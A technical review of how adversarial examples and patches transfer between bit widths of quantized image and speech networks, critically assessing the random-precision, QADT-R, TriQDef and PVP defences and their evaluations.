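| Alteration | Loss at 8 bits | Loss at 2 bits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
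| u | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| v | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| w | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The matched objective trains the 8-bit version on u and the 2-bit version on v, with a loss of 4 for each. The joint objective selects w, with a loss of 3. The crossed objective trains the 2-bit version on u and the 8-bit version on v, with a loss of only 1.

If each search finds its true maximum and all widths are equally likely, the losses come in this order for any given weights. The joint loss can't exceed the matched one, because no single alteration can raise the average loss more than using the best alteration for each precision. The crossed loss can't exceed the joint one, because each δ_s raises the loss at its own precision at least as much as alterations made at other precisions do. A network with a low matched loss therefore also has low joint and crossed losses, but low joint and crossed losses don't guarantee a low matched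 loss.

The matched objective should give the best robust accuracy at a fixed precision, since it trains each version on the worst inputs for that version. It does not directly penalize transfer between versions. If the versions remain similar, adversarial examples will still transfer, but there should be fewer of them.

The joint objective should protect well against the attack that targets every precision at once. However, it can leave the network vulnerable to alterations like u and v, so the network should be weaker against an attacker who knows the current precision. The adversarial examples that survive should work at only one or two widths, so transfer between widths should fall.

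Crossed training should reduce transfer most directly, but it is the riskiest of the three because the network can lower the crossed loss without moving any decision boundary away from the images. It can do this by making the gradients at one precision less useful for attacking another. Attacks would then appear to transfer poorly, while robust accuracy at each fixed precision stayed low.

These differences disappear when two versions are nearly identical, because the worst alteration for one is then nearly the worst for the other. The full-precision and 8-bit EEG decoders were nearly identical in this way. Fu and colleagues compared their matched training only with ordinary adversarial training at full precision, so the predictions about the other two objectives remain untested.

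### Robust at every width, or different between widths?

A user who runs the network at a fixed 4 bits to save power needs high robust accuracy against attacks made at 4 bits. Fu and colleagues also wanted to make adversarial examples harder to transfer between precisions, because they planned to draw the precision at random for each prediction.

Suppose network A keeps 50% accuracy when the attack and inference precisions match and 70% when they differ, while network B keeps 60% in both cases. If the attacker and the device each pick one of 13 bit widths at random, they pick the same one 1 time in 13, so A averages 68.5% and B averages 60%. But if the device stays at one precision and the attacker knows it, B is ten points more accurate. A training method that widens the gap between matched and mismatched precisions can therefore raise the average without helping any user who stays at one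 precision.

Fu and colleagues' main results are averages of this kind, so they don't show how robust each width is. The evidence on separate precisions comes from a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, that they adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an 8-bit quantizer and then ran at other widths. Robust accuracy was notably lower when training and attack used the same low precision. Attacks made at one precision were less effective at every other precision, even a close one. Random precision training widened these gaps, especially at the higher precisions. Fu and colleagues recommend using a fixed low precision only in safe surroundings, where efficiency matters more than robustness.

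They explain the poor transfer by quantization noise that the attack cannot learn. An earlier draft of *2-in-1 Accelerator* defines this noise for an activation A and two widths m and n as

S_m · round(A/S_m) − S_n · round(A/S_n), where S_k = (A_max − A_min)/(2^k − 1).

Each term differs from A by at most half a step. The noise can therefore reach 3.5% of the activation's range between 4 and 8 bits, but only 0.013% between 12 and 16 bits. Yet random precision training widened the gaps most between the higher precisions, where attacks should transfer almost perfectly if noise were the main obstacle.

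Separate normalization is a more plausible cause of that widening. At 12 and 16 bits the rounded weights are practically the same, so the two versions differ in little besides their normalization. Fu and colleagues also credit switchable normalization with enlarging the gap, but their comparison changed the normalization and the random draws together, so it can't separate the two effects. Separate normalization also can't explain the gaps in the network they trained at 8 bits only.

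Yu and colleagues measured how adversarial examples transfer in a network with switchable bit widths that had no adversarial training. They used FGSM with ε = 0.007 and tested every pair of precisions. The first row shows dedicated networks under direct attack, and the other rows show the any-precision network.

| Attack precision | Read at 1 bit | Read at 2 bits | Read at 4 bits | Read at 8 bits | Read at full precision |
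|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, same precision | 75.09% | 72.80% | 70.45% | 70.23% | 70.00% |
| 1 bit | 75.65% | 83.87% | 84.78% | 84.87% | 84.25% |
| 2 bits | 79.45% | 74.91% | 78.18% | 78.77% | 78.55% |
| 4 bits | 81.22% | 78.18% | 72.93% | 74.27% | 75.85% |
| 8 bits | 81.58% | 78.65% | 74.28% | 73.32% | 76.06% |
| Full precision | 81.95% | 80.46% | 78.26% | 78.33% | 75.41% |

When the precisions matched, joint training raised accuracy by 0.6 to 5.4 points over the dedicated networks. Yu and colleagues report that the full-precision model improved by more than 10%, but this holds only for attacks made at 1 bit.

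Between 4 and 8 bits, guessing the wrong precision weakened the attack by at most 1.4 points of accuracy. Attacks made at 1 bit transferred much worse, as they also did between separately trained networks. A simple explanation based on rounding doesn't fit the full-precision results, since examples made at full precision left the 8-bit version with 78.33% accuracy, five points more than examples made at 8 bits did. These two versions differ in more than the number of bits, because the full-precision one has its own normalization and may also skip the clipping and rescaling that come before rounding in Yu and colleagues' quantizer. All these figures come from a weak single-step attack with a small perturbation budget, and they give little indication of how an adversarially trained network would hold up against PGD.

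### What it costs

Random precision training usually lowers accuracy on clean images only a little for the smaller network that Fu and colleagues used, and somewhat more for the larger one. The table compares ordinary adversarial training at full precision with random precision training, for which the network also ran at randomly chosen precisions during the test.

| Dataset and network | Attack in training | Clean accuracy, full precision | Clean accuracy, random precision |
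|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 82.02% | 82.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32 | PGD-7 | 85.25% | 81.52% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 56.31% | 56.20% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32 | PGD-7 | 60.36% | 58.41% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 86.81% | 87.22% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-32 | PGD-7 | 91.07% | 91.05% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | FGSM-RS | 57.60% | 51.09% |
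| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 63.21% |

With larger training budgets of 12 and 16, WideResNet-32 again lost about 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, and PreActResNet-18 lost less than half a point. The gain of nearly eight points on ImageNet is surprising because the same weights have to work in more versions of the network. The gain may come from a difference between the two training runs other than precision.

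These averages may hide differences between widths, but the differences can't be very large for WideResNet-32. Fu and colleagues tested it with three ranges of random precision and at a fixed 4 bits, and its clean accuracy stayed between 81.5% and 84.7%.

Training time depends mainly on how many precisions each batch passes through. Random precision training with PGD-7 needs eight forward and backward passes per batch, seven for the attack and one for the weight update, however many widths the set contains. With 13 widths, the joint objective needs 104 passes to attack and train at all of them, as does a version that makes a separate attack for each width. But random precision training updates each set of normalization parameters on only about one batch in 13.

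Huang and colleagues report that, for networks trained without adversarial examples, their method saves only about 10% of the training time needed for separate networks, because it still runs every width on every batch. Drawing one width per batch saves far more. Fu and colleagues kept the training settings of the original adversarial methods, so a single run takes about as many passes as adversarial training at one precision, while training 13 separate robust networks would take 13 runs.

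## Do adversarial patches cross bit widths, and can training stop them?

An adversarial patch is a small, visible pattern that an attacker pastes over part of an image. Patches made at full precision often fool a network at 2 bits too, although the success rate depends heavily on the attack and the dataset. Two training methods greatly reduce the success of the patches tested against them, but no one has shown that either method works against a patch optimized to fool the defended network at all of its bit widths.

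### Why a patch should survive rounding

The attacker chooses a mask M, which is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and replaces the image x with

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · P,

where the pattern P can have any pixel values. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the patch covers 6×6 of the 32×32 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. An ordinary attack with a budget of 8 can change every pixel by 8 brightness steps, while the patch can change its own pixels by up to 255 but leaves the rest alone. In total, the two attacks can change a colour channel by similar amounts (at most 8,192 and 9,180 steps), but the patch concentrates the change in 36 pixels.

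Rounding erases small changes to an activation more easily than large ones, so a patch's concentrated changes are more likely to survive it. A patch also has to work on many images and in many positions, so it probably pushes each image far past the decision boundary. It should therefore still work at another precision unless switching shifts the class scores enough to bring the image back across the boundary. This could happen if a low-precision network clips the large activations that the patch causes.

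Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found strong activations at the patch's position in the first three convolutional layers at 32, 8, 4 and 2 bits. Rounding in these layers therefore doesn't remove the patch's signal, but the activation images don't show how much the patch changes the class scores.

They conclude that patches cross bit widths better than pixel-level attacks, which alter the whole image slightly. At small budgets, their quantized networks resisted PGD better than the full-precision ones. But at ε = 0.04, PGD reduced accuracy to almost nothing at every bit width, so the strength of the attack may matter more than whether it uses a patch.

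### How often patches transfer

*TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) took patches made at full precision and tested them on networks of the same architecture trained with quantization-aware training. The patches came from two attacks. LAVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise) optimizes a patch over random images and positions. GAP (Google adversarial patch) also averages the gradient over random rotations and scales, a technique called expectation over transformation. The table gives the success rates of 6×6 patches on CIFAR-10.

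| Network | LAVAN, full precision | LAVAN, 8-bit | LAVAN, 2-bit | GAP, full precision | GAP, 8-bit | GAP, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 86.43% | 83.24% | 73.08% | 84.40% | 56.69% | 47.91% |
| ResNet-20 | 87.22% | 83.73% | 74.18% | 84.71% | 59.61% | 50.31% |
| VGG-19 | 88.95% | 85.56% | 77.19% | 95.79% | 59.65% | 40.69% |
| VGG-16 | 87.17% | 84.73% | 76.67% | 95.71% | 64.24% | 48.90% |

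On ResNet-56, LAVAN's success rate fell 13 percentage points between full precision and 2 bits, while GAP's fell 36. Part of the difference probably arises because, in the 2024 experiments, a GAP patch had to make the network choose one particular class, whereas a LAVAN patch only had to cause a wrong answer. If rounding changes the prediction from the target class to another wrong class, GAP fails even though the network is still wrong.

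Most of the drop in GAP's success rate occurred at 8 bits, where rounding changes the numbers very little. Retraining may explain this for ResNet-56, because GAP still succeeded on 82.40% of images when Guesmi and colleagues used dynamic quantization, which rounds a trained network as it runs, without retraining it. But on the other three networks, dynamic quantization reduced GAP's success rate to between 42% and 54%, so retraining can't be the whole explanation.

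LAVAN doesn't always transfer well either. On ImageNet, its success rate against ResNet-34 fell from 98.08% at full precision to 52.25% at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues reported these figures for quantization-aware training in 2024, but the 2026 version of *TriQDef* reports them for post-training quantization.

The GAP results also changed between the two papers. In the 2024 paper, the success rate against ResNet-20 rose from 49.61% at 8 bits to 58.31% at 2 bits, but in the 2026 paper it fell from 59.61% to 50.31%. The steady decline in the table is therefore uncertain, although GAP did much worse on quantized networks than at full precision in both papers.

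Changing the network's design made little difference to how often LAVAN patches worked. A patch made on the full-precision ResNet-20 fooled the 2-bit ResNet-56 on 75.21% of images, slightly more often than a patch made on ResNet-56 itself.

### Low cosine similarity, high edge similarity

To look for an explanation, Guesmi and colleagues compared the gradients of the loss with respect to the input across bit widths. The cosine similarity between the full precision gradient and those at 5, 4 or 2 bits was only 0.05 or 0.06, and between pairs of low bit widths it was 0.10 to 0.25. By the linear rule, a similarity of 0.05 means that an attacker must move the image 20 times as far as with the target's own gradient.

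They then treated the gradients as pictures and compared their edges using the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides a picture into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. The cosine similarity between these records was 0.80 to 0.82 for every pair of precisions. They infer that the gradients share a structure that ordinary cosine similarity misses, and that this structure lets patches transfer.

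A HOG similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems, because HOG records contain no negative numbers and even unrelated records can have a high cosine similarity. For example, two long lists of numbers drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. The HOG similarity also barely changed between pairs, while the ordinary cosine similarity varied fivefold. A comparison with unrelated gradients would show how much of the 0.8 comes from shared structure, but Guesmi and colleagues do not report one.

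The transfer doesn't require such a structure, since other attacks also transferred between separately trained networks with nearly unrelated gradients.

### QADT-R: patches, changing precision and noise

The simplest defence is patch-based adversarial training, which pastes patches onto the training images and teaches the network to classify those images correctly. It works best on patches like those used in training. In Guesmi and colleagues' tests on an 8-bit network, 8×8 patches like those used in training succeeded on 40.56% of images, but patches of the same size made at 4 bits succeeded on 71.42%.

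*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* extends patch training in a method called QADT-R. Its first addition is to round both the image and the patch to the current bit width b:

x′ = (1 − M) · Q_b(x) + M · Q_b(P).

The second is to train on these patched images, with the bit widths of the weights and activations drawn at random from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2.

The third addition is gradient noise. Let g be the gradient at the current bit width. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the method replaces it with

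g̃ = g + α · (β · g/‖g‖ + γ · ξ),

where α is 0.1, β is 1, γ sets the strength of the noise and ξ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The term with β only lengthens the gradient, so any change of direction comes from the noise. The method does this on half of the training steps, with the stated aim of making it harder for attackers to optimize a patch.

### TriQDef: making the precisions less alike

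TriQDef also trains on patched images, but it adds penalties when different bit widths produce similar features or gradients. All widths share one set of weights and have their own quantizers. To compare two maps A and B, the method calculates

S(A, B) = 0.5 · overlap(A, B) + cos(H(A), H(B)),

where H gives the HOG record and the overlap compares the strongest edges. If each map has 10 edge points and four coincide, the overlap is 2 · 4/(10 + 10), or 0.4. The real calculation uses smooth approximations so that the network can learn from them.

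Let h_{b,l} be the activations of layer l at b bits. The two penalties are then

feature penalty = Σ over l, Σ over b ≠ c of S(h_{b,l}(x′), h_{c,l}(x′)),

gradient penalty = Σ over b ≠ c of S(∇ₓL(f_b(x′), y), ∇ₓL(f_c(x′), y)).

The feature penalty covers only early and middle layers, so that the later layers can still agree on what the image shows. The full loss is

L_total = L_clean + L_patched + 0.8 · feature penalty + 0.5 · gradient penalty.

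The patched-image loss has to make the network robust at each bit width, and the penalties are meant to stop a patch made at one width from working at another.

Training starts at 32 and 8 bits and adds 5, 4 and 2 bits later, because very low precision makes early training unstable. The whole procedure takes 1.47 to 1.60 times as long as quantization-aware training. It adds no work at inference, where the device runs the network once at its chosen bit width.

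### How much the defences reduce success

The table shows success rates for LAVAN patches on CIFAR-10 alongside accuracy on clean images. Except in the first row, the patches differed from those used in training, for example in size, position or the precision at which the attacker made them. The networks were ResNet-56, except for QADT-R, which used ResNet-54.

| Training | Success, full precision | Success, 4-bit | Success, 2-bit | Clean, full precision | Clean, 4-bit | Clean, 2-bit |
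|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization-aware only | 86.4% | 76.2% | 73.1% | 89.4% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| Random precision training | 87.8% | 77.9% | 76.3% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Patch training | 77.2% | 67.8% | 65.3% | 88.2% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| QADT-R | 30.1% | 22.3% | 21.0% | 87.9% | 77.2% | 75.1% |
| TriQDef | 35.6% | 29.1% | 27.3% | 89.4% | 78.2% | 75.8% |

Random precision training gave no protection against these patches. This is surprising, because Guesmi and colleagues found that adversarial training with PGD cut LAVAN's success rate against a full-precision ResNet-20 from 87.29% to 44.01%, and random precision training normally uses PGD too. The table covers only fixed bit widths, so it doesn't show whether choosing one at random for each prediction would help.

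Both new defences reduce attack success by more than the claimed 40 percentage points compared with random precision training. Compared with patch training, TriQDef's reduction falls just short of that at 4 and 2 bits. The gain over no defence was smaller on ImageNet, where TriQDef reduced LAVAN's success at 2 bits from 49–55% to 21–27% across four network designs.

Both defenses reduce clean accuracy modestly, but by more than their papers sometimes claim. QADT-R lost 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 across its five bit widths, although its paper claims a drop of less than 2%. TriQDef lost nothing at full precision and up to 2.4 points at lower widths, although one passage of the 2026 paper puts the loss below 1%.

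QADT-R's reported results are inconsistent, so the size of its gains is uncertain. In the main comparison, attack success on CIFAR-10 falls from 28.5% at full precision to 19.3% at 2 bits. But in the study that removes one component at a time, the complete method's figures rise from 24.8% to 31.3%.

The 2025 preprint of *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique) reports the same LAVAN and GAP success rates as the 2026 version but describes a different training method. Its loss has no term for classifying patched images correctly, and its ImageNet patches measure 64×64 pixels instead of 50×50. It is therefore unclear which method produced the results.

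It is also hard to tell how much TriQDef's penalties contribute. Without the feature penalty, familiar patches succeeded on 55.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 2 bits, compared with 26.2% for the full method. But with plain patch training, which has neither penalty, they succeeded on only 39.7%. The gradient penalty would thus have to make patch training much less effective on its own but much more effective when combined with the feature penalty.

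### Gradient masking and the missing attack

QADT-R adds noise only during training, so an attacker who has the finished network can compute its gradients without noise. The method therefore doesn't hide gradients the way random noise at inference would. Gradient masking is still a concern because the noise is meant to disrupt the attacker's optimization, and training could leave the network with masked gradients.

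Even so, masking from this noise could explain only a small part of QADT-R's reported gain. When *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* removed the noise on CIFAR-10, attack success rose by 2 to 3 percentage points for familiar patches and about 5 points for unfamiliar ones. The paper describes this as the largest effect of any component, but its reported numbers show it is the smallest.

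TriQDef's gradient penalty carries a greater risk because, as in crossed training, the network can reduce the penalty without becoming harder to fool. PatchAttack offers a partial test because it needs no gradients and adapts the patch to the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 43.2% of images at full precision, compared with 32.4% for LAVAN, but at 2 bits it succeeded on 20.7%, compared with 26.2% for LAVAN. LAVAN therefore understates the network's vulnerability at full precision, but this isn't clear evidence of masking, since PatchAttack also beat LAVAN by about ten points against plain patch training.

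A stronger test would jointly optimize one patch against all the bit widths of the defended network. Guesmi and colleagues describe a suitable procedure, which draws a bit width and random positions at each step and updates the patch through the corresponding quantizer. They present it for making patches during training and for adaptive settings, but they report no success rate for it against a finished TriQDef network. QADT-R also makes its training patches at several precisions, but it has not been tested with a patch optimized jointly against its final weights.

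Some attacks in these experiments may also have been too weak. In the QADT-R paper, an adversarially trained full-precision network scored 78.25% on clean images and 74.53% under PGD-20 at ε = 0.03. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8% under the same number of steps at a nearly identical ε. Even attacks designed for a particular defence can be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them with such adaptive attacks.

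## What does choosing the precision at random at inference claim to gain?

*Double-Win Quant* claims that a network that draws its bit width at random for each prediction is more robust and more efficient than an adversarially trained network at full precision. In Fu and colleagues' tests on networks trained against PGD, random precision raised robust accuracy under PGD by 9 to 14 percentage points. The tests assume an attacker who guesses a single bit width, and nearly all of the robust accuracy was measured when that guess was wrong. A similar defence for speech recognition needs no retraining, but an attack designed to beat it succeeded on every recording.

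### Why an unpredictable precision should help

*Double-Win Quant* reports that attacks transfer poorly between versions of a network quantized to different precisions after ordinary adversarial training. An attacker who has the weights can compute a strong attack on any one version, but can't know which version will read the image, because the device picks its bit width at random only when the image arrives. The defence can therefore work without making any single precision more robust, as long as an alteration that fools one precision fails at most of the others.

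Fu and colleagues drew the idea from two lines of earlier work. Adding random noise to a network's input can give a provable level of robustness, and small changes to the weights complement this noise because they affect the loss on every image. Ensembles also resist attack better than a single network, but they need storage and computing time for every member. Fu and colleagues view one network that can run at 13 bit widths as an ensemble whose members share their weights, and the device runs only one member per prediction. Random precision training, which draws a bit width for each batch, keeps every member accurate and should make attacks transfer even less.

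Other evidence suggests that versions of a network at different precisions may not differ enough. Hao and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet50 and its 8-bit version mostly failed on the same attacked images, and PGD examples remained almost as effective when transferred between the full-precision and 8-bit EEG decoders. The case for random precision therefore depends heavily on Fu and colleagues' own transfer measurements.

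### From a matrix of accuracies to one number

They arranged those measurements in a matrix. Each row is an attack precision s, each column is an inference precision t, and the entry R(s, t) is the robust accuracy when the network reads at t bits the examples made at s bits. The diagonal holds the cases where the attacker guessed correctly. If the attacker and the device each draw a precision from the same set Q, with every precision equally likely, the expected accuracy is the average of the whole matrix:

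average robust accuracy = (1/|Q|²) · Σ over s in Q, Σ over t in Q of R(s, t).

An invented example with three precisions shows what the average includes.

| Attack precision | Read at 4 bits | Read at 8 bits | Read at 16 bits | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 42% | 66% | 66% | 58% |
| 8 bits | 68% | 48% | 64% | 60% |
| 16 bits | 68% | 64% | 54% | 62% |

The average accuracy across all nine entries is 60%. An attacker who always knew the current precision would reduce accuracy to 48%, the average of the diagonal. An attacker who didn't know it but always attacked at 4 bits would reduce it to 58%.

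Fu and colleagues measured four such matrices on PreActResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Three came from networks with ordinary adversarial training and an 8-bit quantizer. In these, the average accuracy over all precisions was higher than the accuracy of the same kind of network at full precision, which was 51.2% with PGD-7 training and 47.1% with FGSM-RS training. This suggests random precision inference may help even without random precision training. The fourth matrix came from a network with random precision training and had larger gaps between the diagonal and the other entries.

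With the default set of 4 to 16 bits, the attack and inference precisions match in only 13 of the matrix's 169 entries, so the average is a poor measure of robustness against an attacker who knows the current precision. PreActResNet-18 averaged 65.15% under PGD-20. If the matched entries averaged 51.17%, the same as the full-precision baseline, the mismatched entries would average 66.3%. The overall average would be the same if the matched entries were all zero and the rest averaged 70.6%.

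A wider set of precisions also makes the attacker less likely to guess the right one, which is why Fu and colleagues recommend a wide range. They tried the ranges 4–8, 4–12, 4–16, 8–12 and 8–16 bits, and each gave higher robust accuracy than adversarial training at full precision. But each added precision helps less than the one before. If matched attacks leave 50% accuracy and mismatched ones 66%, a set of five precisions averages 62.8%, a set of 13 averages 64.8%, and no set could exceed 66%.

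### The gains against PGD

The table compares adversarial training at full precision with the complete method, which uses random precision in both training and inference. The device drew precisions from 4 to 16 bits. The attack was PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PGD with 10 steps at ε = 4 on ImageNet. Free training is a form of adversarial training that takes less computation because it uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights.

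| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | Robust accuracy, full precision | Robust accuracy, random precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 51.17% | 65.15% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32 | PGD-7 | 54.61% | 66.75% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | FGSM-RS | 41.76% | 59.33% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32 | FGSM-RS | 45.33% | 60.07% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 27.97% | 41.74% |
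| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32 | PGD-7 | 31.06% | 40.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | FGSM-RS | 30.28% | 37.93% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Free | 32.77% | 42.88% |

The gain did not generally come from giving up accuracy on clean images. With PGD-7 training, clean accuracy never fell by more than four points, and with Free training on ImageNet it rose from 60.21% to 64.58%.

After training with plain FGSM, which often fails to protect against attacks that take many steps, random precision raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 much more for PreActResNet-18 (from 41.48% to 64.08%) than for WideResNet-32 (from 40.78% to 50.70%). The size of the gain after FGSM-RS training is uncertain because Fu and colleagues report the full-precision PreActResNet-18's robust accuracy as 47.1% alongside the transfer matrices but 41.76% in the main results, apparently for the same attack. The gain is 12.2 points from the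 first baseline and 17.6 from the second.

Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 made little difference. PreActResNet-18's random precision score fell from 65.15% to 64.88% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 41.74% to 42.10% on CIFAR-100. The small rise may be chance, since the attack and the defence both draw their precision at random. But extra steps at one precision may not help much at another, so PGD-100 is not a much harder test of this defence than PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, the gain over full precision on CIFAR-10 was only about seven points.

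The gains also grew with the perturbation budget. For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gain over full precision was 14.0 points at ε = 8, 18.9 at ε = 12 and 23.3 at ε = 16. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method suits harsher conditions. But the pattern is strange if attacks fail only because a change of precision moves them back across the decision boundary. A larger budget lets the attack push further past the boundary, which should improve transfer and shrink the gain. The comparison does not cleanly test that explanation, because the networks were trained with a different budget each time.

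All the baselines run at full precision, and the attack on each one targets the same network that classifies the image. The attack on the random precision network targets the wrong precision 12 times out of 13. The comparison therefore combines the effects of quantization, a different training method, separate normalization and a mismatch between attacker and target. To separate them, we would need to test the network trained with random precision against attacks at each fixed precision.

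Mismatch alone can produce a gain of this size. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under PGD computed on itself and 64.2% under PGD computed on a separately trained copy, and both copies ran at full precision. If a device chose at random among 13 such copies, and the attacker also chose one at random, the average would be

(50.0 + 12 × 64.2) / 13 = 63.1%.

This is close to the 65.15% that Fu and colleagues report for PreActResNet-18, although the networks and the number of attack steps differ. If both results are right, two bit widths of one network are about as different to an attacker as two separately trained networks. That is plausible for 4 and 16 bits, but it would be remarkable for 12 and 16 bits because the rounded weights are almost identical.

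### An attacker who guesses once

In these tests, the attacker has the weights and knows which precisions the device may use. For each attack, the attacker draws one precision at random from that set and computes the adversarial example at that precision. The device then draws its own precision from the same set.

Fu and colleagues say they make this assumption "without losing generality" and give two reasons. First, attacking at a precision outside the set would only raise the network's accuracy, because their matrices show poor transfer from precisions the device doesn't use. Second, an attacker might prefer the precisions that work best, but the device could respond by drawing the more robust precisions more often. For simplicity, they let both sides draw at random.

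Both reasons concern which single precision the attacker should pick, but an attacker with the weights can run the joint attack on all 13 instead. The transfer matrix has no row for that attack, so its average can't represent the strongest attack available to someone who knows the set of precisions. The assumption does lose generality, and the ordinary white-box attacker against a randomized defence knows how the device draws its precision.

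The score also counts only one prediction per image. If an image fools the network at 4 of the 13 precisions, the device answers correctly about 69% of the time. But the device draws a new precision for each prediction, so an attacker who submits the same image five times has an 84% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Whether this matters depends on the use. A camera at a locked door may allow several attempts, while a car passing a road sign takes many pictures but may combine them before acting.

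### What it saves, and what a device can trade

Fu and colleagues designed the method for small connected devices, which have little power to spare and may be exposed to attack. Earlier chips that defended against adversarial examples ran an extra network to detect them, which used time and energy. Random precision inference runs the network once and needs no detector, and most of its predictions use far fewer than 32 bits.

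How much computation random precision saves depends on what it is compared with. Nagel and colleagues' factor of 16 between 32 and 8 bits implies that the computation needed for multiplication grows roughly with the square of the bit width. The table applies that rule to the settings Fu and colleagues tried on WideResNet-32, with computation at a fixed 8 bits set to 1. These figures are estimates, not measurements from Fu and colleagues' hardware.

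| Setting | Average bit width | Estimated cost | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 32 | 16 | 1 |
| Random, 4 to 16 bits | 10 | 1.78 | 1 in 13 |
| Random, 4 to 12 bits | 8 | 1.10 | 1 in 9 |
| Random, 4 to 8 bits | 6 | 0.59 | 1 in 5 |
| Fixed 4 bits | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

Random precision from 4 to 16 bits takes about a ninth of the computation of full precision, but by the same rule it takes 78% more than a fixed 8-bit network, which an engineer would otherwise be likely to use. The device must also store its weights at the widest precision in the set. The method therefore reduces resource use when it replaces a robust full-precision network, but usually increases it when the network has already been quantized.

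The table also shows how a device could trade robustness for energy efficiency while running. It could pick its precision at random from 4 to 16 bits where attacks are likely, narrow the range when the battery runs low, and stay at 4 bits in safe surroundings. Fu and colleagues switched WideResNet-32 between the four low-precision settings without retraining it, and recorded its robust accuracy and average energy efficiency at each. A narrower range saves energy but weakens the defence, because it removes the higher precisions and makes it easier for the attacker to guess which precision is in use.

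Their accelerator, a chip design for networks that change precision, further improves speed and energy efficiency. In simulations with six networks, it processed 1.41 to 2.88 times as much work per second as Bit Fusion and 1.15 to 4.59 times as much as Stripes, two earlier designs with adjustable precision. Its energy efficiency was up to 7.58 times as high as theirs. It also processed up to 36.5 times as much work per second as DNNGuard, a chip that runs a detection network alongside the main one. The gains over Bit Fusion and Stripes come from the circuits and the scheduling of the work, so they would benefit any network with several precisions, whether or not it chose its precision at random.

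### Random precision in speech recognition

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) applies the same idea to speech recognition, without adversarial training or any other retraining. The recognizer picks one of three floating-point formats at random for each recording: FP32 (full precision), FP16 or BF16. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 keeps the range of FP32 and has only 7 bits for the fraction, compared with 10 in FP16, so it rounds more coarsely.

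Attacks on speech recognition usually aim at a particular sentence. The project's demonstration page, *Precision Varying Prediction*, has a recording of "Will you forgive me now" that the recognizer transcribes as "Paul sticks to his theme". In that recording, the speech is about 22 decibels stronger than the added noise. The word error rate measures how far the transcript is from the attacker's sentence:

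word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / (words in the attacker's sentence).

A rate of zero means the attacker succeeded completely. If the recognizer had output "Paul sticks to his team", the word error rate would be 20%. The sentence would also count as wrong in the sentence error rate, which is the share of sentences with any error. A high rate is good for the defender, but it doesn't mean that the recognizer transcribed the original words.

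*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* covers four kinds of speech recognizer: CTC models, which label short slices of audio and merge the labels into text; seq2seq models, which write the transcript piece by piece; a Transformer; and Whisper, a large pretrained recognizer from OpenAI. Each kind has versions trained in the three formats. The paper uses a Carlini-Wagner attack for audio and a psychoacoustic attack, which starts from the Carlini-Wagner result and hides the noise where people hear it least. Each attack produced 100 examples per model from LibriSpeech, a collection of English recordings. The table shows how often the models trained and attacked in FP32 still produced the attacker's exact sentence.

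| Model | Carlini-Wagner, read in FP32 | Read in FP16 | Read in BF16 | Random format | Psychoacoustic, random format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 100% | 72% | 17% | 61.1% | 60.7% |
| seq2seq | 100% | 52% | 23% | 58.8% | 52.2% |
| Transformer | 100% | 65% | 43% | 68.7% | 87.0% |
| Whisper | 100% | 28% | 39% | 56.2% | 77.0% |

Random precision stopped some attacks, but in every row of the table more than half still produced the attacker's exact sentence. Many of the others came close to it. For the CTC model under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the average word error rate was 10.9%, or about one wrong word in nine. Across all 12 versions and both attacks, between 34% and 88% of attacks succeeded completely. A 34% success rate is about the lowest that a random choice among three formats can achieve, since the device picks the attacker's format a third of the time.

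The German results were similar. On recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, between 39% and 59% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on the CTC and seq2seq models still succeeded with random precision.

The kind of attack probably explains much of why two 16-bit formats can disrupt an attack when even 8-bit rounding barely weakened PGD in the EEG decoders. A Carlini-Wagner recording may only just produce the attacker's target sentence, so a small shift in the scores can change a word. The CTC results fit this explanation, since 72% to 85% of the attacks transferred between FP32 and FP16, but only 17% to 33% transferred to or from the coarser BF16. The seq2seq models don't follow the same pattern, as only 5% of the attacks made in FP16 still worked in FP32.

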